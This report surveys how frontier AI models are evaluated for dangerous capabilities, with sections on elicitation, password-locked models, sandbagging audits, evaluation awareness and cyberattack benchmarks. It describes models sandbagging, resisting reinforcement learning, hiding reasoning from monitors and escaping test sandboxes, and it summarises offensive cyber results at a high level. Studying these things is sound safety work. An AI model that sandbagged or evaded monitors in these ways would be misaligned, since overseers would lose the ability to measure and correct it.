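A larger budget can be more dangerous even when it takes more tokens per success. In AISI's hypothetical example, if every run used its whole budget, each success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget (2 million divided by 5%) and 167 million at the large one. A criminal who would accept any victim would do better with short runs, but one set on a particular, difficult target might succeed only with long ones. To rule out a capability, an evaluator should therefore use the largest budget that the relevant attacker could afford, even if it yields fewer successes per token.

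Small fixed budgets are still useful for comparing models, so AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for tracking trends. McFadyen and colleagues prefer to compare generations at matched budgets across a wide range. Either approach requires evaluators to report the budget, and many don't. The researchers reviewed 61 published sources on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

Telling models whether each answer was right may also make a test less realistic. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

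An attacker often gets this kind of feedback from the target, because an exploit either gives access or doesn't. But the exam's feedback is always correct and getting it carries no risk, while a failed exploit may alert the defenders. Someone planning laboratory work may not learn that a step was wrong until much later, if at all, so the result without feedback is more realistic for tasks like that.

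Even the condition without feedback is scored somewhat leniently. A run counts as a success if any of its answers was right, although a user would have to work out which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the right answer, which would recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

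Evaluators would save a lot of money if they could predict high-budget performance by extending a curve fitted to cheap runs. That curve can't stay a straight line on a logarithmic scale indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026), which gave agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, instead fits an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. This curve fits averages across tasks well, but the curves for single tasks vary widely. If the runs stop before the average curve starts to bend, the ceiling will be hard to estimate.

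Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs with a cap of 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. They were less successful at predicting which additional tasks a new model would be able to complete, and a developer worried about one dangerous task needs that prediction.

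## What do prompting, tools and fine-tuning reveal that a plain test misses?

A plain test gives a model a task, a standard prompt and a few basic tools. It can miss anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a dangerous ability. A larger token budget only gives the same model more room to work, but evaluators can also change the prompt, the tools or the model itself. Better prompts have unpredictable effects, and tools help greatly on some tasks and not at all on others. Fine-tuning the model on the task reveals the most, but it usually requires correct answers to train on.

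### How each method works

A language model continues the text it receives, so the wording of a request affects the quality of the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators try to get better answers, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing the same knowledge with several wordings and using the same prompting techniques on every model in a comparison.

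Evaluators can easily overestimate how much a prompt helps. Suppose they try 16 equally good prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate with each is 50%. Chance makes each measured rate vary by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 16 will look about 9 points better than it really is. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its effect on another.

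A scaffold can keep track of what the model has tried, split a job among several copies of the model, or supply specialised software. The gain can be very large, as it was when GPT-4 Turbo got a new scaffold. But a tool helps only if it supplies something the model lacks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave an OpenAI model a web browser for biology and hacking tests. Browsing accounted for much of its improvement in biology. On the hacking exercises, 74% of the time the model didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

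Another method is to let the model make many attempts and pick the best. Someone with ten candidate exploits can run them all to see which works, but ten laboratory plans are no more useful than one to someone who can't tell which is best. Taking the most common answer helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

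Developers can also avoid refusals by testing a version of the model that never had refusal training or by training the released version to comply. Both methods let the test measure knowledge that refusals would otherwise hide, without adding new knowledge.

Fine-tuning goes further by adjusting the model's weights to improve its performance on a particular kind of task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and the training program reinforces those that score well. Either method can bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and a higher score doesn't show which has happened. The difference hardly matters when assessing the risk of misuse, provided the attacker could do the same training.

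### Expressing the gains as training compute

Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for such gains in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on the original training to get the same improvement. Let S(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C and tested plainly. If a better scaffold raises that score to S′, the compute-equivalent gain is

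C′ / C, where S(C′) = S′.

If a model scores 40% on a test without a scaffold and 50% with one, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50% without one, the scaffold is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published methods and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

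These figures come from published successes, so they probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. The unit also applies to only one benchmark at a time. A browser might help as much as a huge amount of extra training on questions about recent events, but not at all on algebra. In METR's 2024 experiments on agents built from GPT-4, OpenAI's later training of the model raised scores more than METR's work on prompts and tools did. That is awkward for outside evaluators, who can usually change the prompts and tools but not the model.

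### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The most determined attackers can modify a model after its developer releases it. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

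The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. They also tried several cheaper methods.

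| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal, browsing and biology training | Written questions about biological threats | From zero to above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| The same training | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Still below the expert baseline |
| Taking the most common of many answers | Biology troubleshooting and practical knowledge | No gain |
| Training on hacking exercises | Professional-level exercises | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
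| The same training | Simulated networks | No successes without hints |
| Imitating a stronger model's solutions, or picking the best of several next steps | Hacking exercises | Gains of at most four percentage points |

A plain test would have badly underestimated the model on the written biology questions, because its score of zero came entirely from refusals. Fine-tuning barely changed the hacking scores. The original model never refused those exercises, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Training on more hacking exercises did little to fix these weaknesses.

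Repeated attempts helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once. An attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every biology test in the main comparison except one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

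The study supports that conclusion for the attacker it describes, but it does not test a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and that further pre-training might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Developers also work hardest to fix general weaknesses like those that limited the model in cybersecurity. By 2026, leading models were taking over whole simulated networks.

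### When is elicitation good enough?

Evaluators can't prove that no better method exists, but they can show that they searched carefully, for example by keeping the tasks they use to improve a method strictly separate from the tasks they use to measure the result. Wallace and colleagues trained on easier hacking exercises, used a second public set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating through the browser.

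A stated effort budget matters too, because failing after an afternoon's work rules out far less than failing after spending several million dollars.

A second team provides a tougher check if it can choose its own methods. OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on four further biology tests, where the retrained model scored about as well as o3. This checked OpenAI's choice of tests more than its elicitation, since both sets of results came from the same retrained model. In GPT-4 Turbo's case, a different team built the new scaffold, and the scaffold's success showed that the original elicitation had been far from sufficient.

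Finally, a developer needs a margin for methods that people invent after the test. Suppose its threshold is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and it expects better scaffolds to double horizons before its next test. It then has to treat a measured horizon of eight hours as reaching the threshold. If the measurement is six hours with an interval from four to ten, the developer can't rule out that better scaffolds will bring the model to the threshold. The margin should be larger for a model with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody finds a better method.

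If several elicitation methods each improve a model's results only slightly, that is weak evidence that the model has little ability left to uncover, because the methods may share a blind spot. OpenAI's methods did, since they relied on simple scaffolds. Researchers can test an elicitation method directly by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether the method brings it out.

### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

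Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password can measure the true ability, and the elicitation method has to recover it without the password. The share recovered is

R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (true score − locked score).

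If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 82% has recovered 95% of the hidden ability.

The experiments covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, multiple-choice questions and a toy task. When the model had to write a long answer, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others. But when Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model only on a subject in which it had never hidden its ability, the abilities it did hide mostly remained locked.

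*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on models whose abilities were hidden behind a password, either alone or combined with circuit-breaking, a safety technique that reroutes a model's internal activity. Prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but activation steering, which pushes that activity in a chosen direction during a run, could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

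*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) overturned part of that result. Its method sets the activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of giving it a push. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94 and 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The method needed only two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples. It also recovered 94% and 99% in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it recovered only 44% in a third and failed on circuit-broken models.

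The method is hard to use in real evaluations because it needs a situation in which the model is known to answer honestly. Researchers who password-locked a model can create that situation by entering the password, but evaluators facing a model that might be sandbagging have no password and may not know which of its answers are honest. Le and colleagues also found that the correction a model needs depends on whether a prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused it to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which works on similar internal methods, still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

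### What happened when auditors didn't know where to look

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and an auditing team had to work out which ones, and on which of five benchmarks. One sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to test for false alarms.

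The auditors first had 160 person-hours and were not allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, and the only model they were confident should be deployed, Cedar, was not one of those three. One of the harmless models was a small public model with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The auditors thought it was very likely sandbagging because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size.

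Reading transcripts had worked quite well in an easier practice game, but Cedar's mistakes looked just like a weaker model's. Prompting misled the auditors because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task. The auditors also tried probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar, but some of the harmless habits also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

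In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. For each task, they trained repeatedly on one correct demonstration written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above its true level on every task they tried, and the auditors correctly identified it. They still got only two of the five right, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task. When the researchers did that training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

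Sandbagging had lowered Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must have improved its performance as well as removing the sandbagging. Harmless models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. But developers mainly need to know what a model can do, and the higher score is a better measure of that, whatever caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

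Two other kinds of training did not work. One taught the models not to refuse, which brought refusals close to zero but didn't raise the scores of either sandbagging model. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, and Taylor and colleagues think they succeeded because their training examples were closer to the test tasks. A model trained not to refuse may therefore still sandbag when developers test it.

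Training on other benchmarks raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises, by 17 points after one science question, but didn't raise Oak's at all. A model that hid only its most dangerous ability would be more like Oak, so evaluators would need correct demonstrations of the dangerous task itself.

### Would fine-tuning expose a model that sandbagged on its own?

Fine-tuning should help expose sandbagging because a sandbagging model still has the ability it is hiding. A little training should bring that ability out, whereas a model that can't do the task should need much more. The experiments support this argument, though their scope is limited. Every password-locked model in the auditing game reached its full performance after training on one correct demonstration of the right task.

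Two sandbagging models are a small sample. If a method succeeds on both, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is only 22%. Researchers also installed the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning, which may make it unusually easy to undo, and even a much larger sample would not fix that. When Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small models doing a toy task, models trained from scratch to hide an ability took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. The amount was still small, but nobody knows how much data it would take to unlock a model that underperforms strategically without having been deliberately trained to.

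A more immediate limit is that fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model. The locked models outperformed the weaker model but stayed well below their true level, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. An evaluator who relied on such demonstrations could conclude that a strong model was only slightly better than its predecessor.

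Demonstrations are also hardest to get where they matter most. Experts can write a correct answer to a biology question, but they can't easily write out a month of original AI research or a solution to a problem that no human can solve. Taylor and colleagues add that training a reasoning model on another model's work may disrupt its own way of reasoning, so a low score after fine-tuning could reflect damage from the training.

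Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise good work but no demonstrations. However, it can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. Greenblatt and colleagues' main method collected 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in those 32,000 attempts. In their experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability but failed in mathematics when the locked model started from a very low level.

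A model might also resist the training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models did resist it, but fine-tuning on correct examples quickly recovered their abilities. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model could also perform well during training to avoid being changed, then underperform again elsewhere.

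A low score after fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task is therefore much stronger evidence of inability than a low score after prompting alone. This evidence should be convincing for today's models on tasks that experts can do and check, but it is considerably weaker when the only demonstrations come from a weaker model. An outside tester who can't train the model is in the same position as AISI's auditors in the first phase.

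### What 2026 models show about evaluation awareness

A model that sandbags only on dangerous-capability tests has to recognise them. Evaluation awareness is common in recent models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments suggesting it was being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording. The clear cases came mostly from scenarios that were extreme or recognisable as tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

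These percentages aren't rates of sandbagging. A capture-the-flag exercise is obviously a test, and a model that recognises it as one may still try to win. Awareness lowers the score only if the model also has a reason to do badly. The percentages also don't capture all awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In July 2026, Anthropic chose its main audit examples from runs in which the model didn't say it was being evaluated, but cautioned that this was far from enough to settle the matter.

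Evaluators often look for sandbagging in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being pushed to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised in September, says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

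Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of sandbagging. This is evidence against obvious sandbagging in everyday work, but weaker evidence against subtle underperformance on dangerous tasks, which rarely come up there. OpenAI's result with Astra also shows that a leading model can, at least under pressure, underperform in ways a monitor misses.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But METR considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and asked for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model was already in public use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk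 Report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Risk Report also disclosed an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Without public use as a check, the case that this model isn't hiding anything has to rest on testing and on what Anthropic observes when its staff use it.

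## Where do models begin to fail at cyberattacks?

The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail short security exercises, and they can take over simulated company networks that nobody is watching. They begin to fail when they have to find and exploit new flaws in the best-protected software. They also fail about half the time in one set of exercises that requires them to avoid detection. Little is known about how they would do against defenders who fight back.

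### From planted weaknesses to unknown flaws

Cyber tests range from exercises that isolate one skill to simulated attacks that involve dozens. Most require the model to produce an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to give an attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

| Type of test | What the model has to do | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercise | Find a planted weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text | The model lacks one particular skill |
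| Known flaw | Write an exploit for a flaw that the test describes | The model can't turn a flaw into control of the program |
| Unknown flaw | Find a flaw without a hint, then exploit it | The model missed the flaw, or the software had no usable one |
| Simulated network | Complete a chain of steps across several machines | One step was too hard, or the model lost track of its plan |

Models have improved quickly at the short exercises. No model could complete AISI's expert-level ones before April 2025, but a year later AISI found that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a similar test: 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its exercises because they were saturated, and a pass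 no longer separates the leading models. A failure would still be informative, since a model that can't exploit a planted weakness is unlikely to break into a real network.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, using 41 from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, so a failed attempt shows how far the model got. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%.

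Much of the gap between those two results could come from how successes are counted. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, whereas Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeed. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, a model would exploit about 98% of the flaws within five attempts. Mythos 5.1 probably wouldn't do that well, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

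In Anthropic's Firefox test, a model has to turn crashes that an earlier Claude found in Firefox 147 into a working exploit. Claude Opus 5 failed mostly in the second half of the task, getting at least halfway in 87% of its 250 attempts but finishing only 52%. The stronger Mythos 5 got halfway in 90% and finished 88%, and Mythos 5.1 finished 98%. The test leaves out the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits would be enough on its own to compromise an ordinary Firefox user.

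Fewer public tests measure whether a model can find a flaw than whether it can exploit one. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Most of those benchmarks test exploit-writing and almost none cleanly test discovery, so the seven-month lead is mostly in writing exploits.

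Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation tests whether models can find flaws in software and exploit them. It has about 830 starting points in 228 fully patched open-source projects, and it gives the model no hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). But it took control of the program's execution on only 17 starting points, about 2%, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

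The newest of these models was better at exploiting flaws, but not at finding them. The 2% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 lacked the skill in every other case, because some of those crashes could not give anyone control of a program. Evaluators can avoid this problem with known flaws by choosing ones that people have already exploited, but when a model fails to exploit an unknown flaw, they often can't tell whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

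Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closer to an attacker's real work. Each of its 226 challenges sets a goal, such as running code on a particular system, and uses current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding flaws that the makers of widely used databases and mobile devices hadn't known about.

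Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the seven Elite. Since it did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, predicted difficulty isn't a reliable scale for locating a boundary. And although Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, it might still be able to solve up to 35% of such challenges (the 95% upper limit).

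Success also depends heavily on the type of target. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems, and 21 of them involve previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs), but only five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing network traffic.

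### AISI's simulated networks

An intrusion into a company requires many of these skills in sequence. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, takes seven steps to attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. The table also includes Zero Energy, a tougher network from AISI.

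| Network | Model | Full takeovers | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
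| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more takeovers would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

Average progress can give a very different impression from full completions. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, moderately more than Opus 4.6's 16, but only Mythos Preview ever reached the end. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average. One explanation is that a few steps around the middle of the network are especially hard, and a model that gets past them can usually finish.

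Completion rates can also jump after a small gain in reliability. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. On the seven steps of Cooling Tower, a 30% completion rate would require only 84% success per step. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the calculation shows why a model can go from never finishing a long attack to finishing it regularly without getting much better at any single step.

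This may be what happened on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped Astra's twelfth run. The network can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, because neither failed on it.

### Why AISI's cyber time horizons need a token cap

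AISI calculates time horizons from its shorter exercises, not its networks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend didn't depend on a single outlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend.

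It is hard to say how much better the two models are, because the longest exercise in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The models passed nearly all of those six, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

The reason is how evaluators fit the curve. With a slope of 0.6, METR's logistic formula predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours would pass a 12-hour task 86% of the time. The predicted rate rises to 98% for a horizon of 1,000 hours and 99.7% for 10,000 hours. If a model passes every task it is given, up to 12 hours long, each longer horizon fits its results better than the last, so there is no best estimate. If the model fails once or twice, the fitting program will find an answer, but it will depend almost entirely on those few failures.

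The cap avoids this problem by making the models fail more often. AISI's July estimate of about 14 hours used a larger budget, which is closer to what a determined attacker could use. But unless AISI added longer exercises between May and July, 14 hours was longer than any task in the suite, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. The lower one is High, the level that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assigns to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model reaches the upper one, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

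- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

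The strongest evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra standard research tools, web access and the source code of widely used, well-protected software, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could check its results and step in for safety, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. This restriction matters because human researchers usually give AI agents both kinds of help, and the Critical definition excludes human help.

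Astra first attacked a web browser. In 29 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

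Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results are compatible, since Irregular tested without internet access and may have used a different standard for "fully hardened". OpenAI's tests also probably gave Astra far more computing power and time for each target. A developer that had relied on Irregular's result alone might have placed the boundary too low.

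The automated benchmarks were less useful for this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test couldn't measure the upper limit of its ability, and OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had seen some of the old flaws during training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still wrote full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are good evidence that its skill went beyond memorised cases.

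The published evidence may not fully meet the definition. The first condition refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI describes only two expert-led successes and gives no success rate across all the targets it tried. Irregular's results help because they include new flaws in databases and phones. Zero Energy now provides some evidence for the second condition, but AISI's results came nearly three months after the rating. OpenAI's conclusion still seems reasonable, because a few successes on targets this difficult are more informative than any number of passes on older tests.

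### Why Anthropic's models have a lower rating

Anthropic uses a different pair of levels. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. In Tier 2, it can run operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 in September 2026 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2.

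This doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was much weaker than Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, but Anthropic's Tier 2 requires all three of full autonomy, new capabilities and adaptive persistence. A model that reliably found and exploited new flaws in well-protected systems could be Critical under OpenAI's policy but only Tier 1 under Anthropic's.

The companies also seem to mean different things by "novel". OpenAI's first condition covers exploiting previously unknown flaws. Mythos 5.1 found flaws in fully patched software in most of its OSS-Fuzz trials, yet Anthropic said it had not seen novel offensive capability. Anthropic presumably means new kinds of attack rather than new examples of familiar ones. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, and again reported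 no sign of novel offensive capability.

Both companies released new models in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. Four months earlier, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. It also showed less tendency to escape from its test environment, though this result concerns its inclination to escape rather than its ability to do so.

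A common test would be a better way to compare the models than these ratings. AISI ran Claude and GPT models on The Last Ones under its own protocol, and the results were close. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with the OpenAI models on Zero Energy would show whether their different ratings reflect different abilities, though the network might be too easy to distinguish the two companies' best models.

The ratings apply to models without safeguards, and most people can't use those versions. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the safeguards intervened in every cyber evaluation and redirected the work to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. As a result, Fable's cyber performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

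Attackers can avoid such safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, but the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Attacks on networks that people defend

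The most important thing missing from these tests is active defense. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In April 2026, AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and announced plans for networks with monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had no security team watching it either.

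Even a small chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model always completes all 32 steps of an attack on an undefended network, but on a defended one each step has an independent 2% chance of alerting a security team that can end the attack. The model would then finish undetected only 52% of the time, or 19% if the chance were 5% per step. If the defenders took hours to respond, a fast model might succeed even after being detected. A perfect score on an undefended network therefore doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a defended one.

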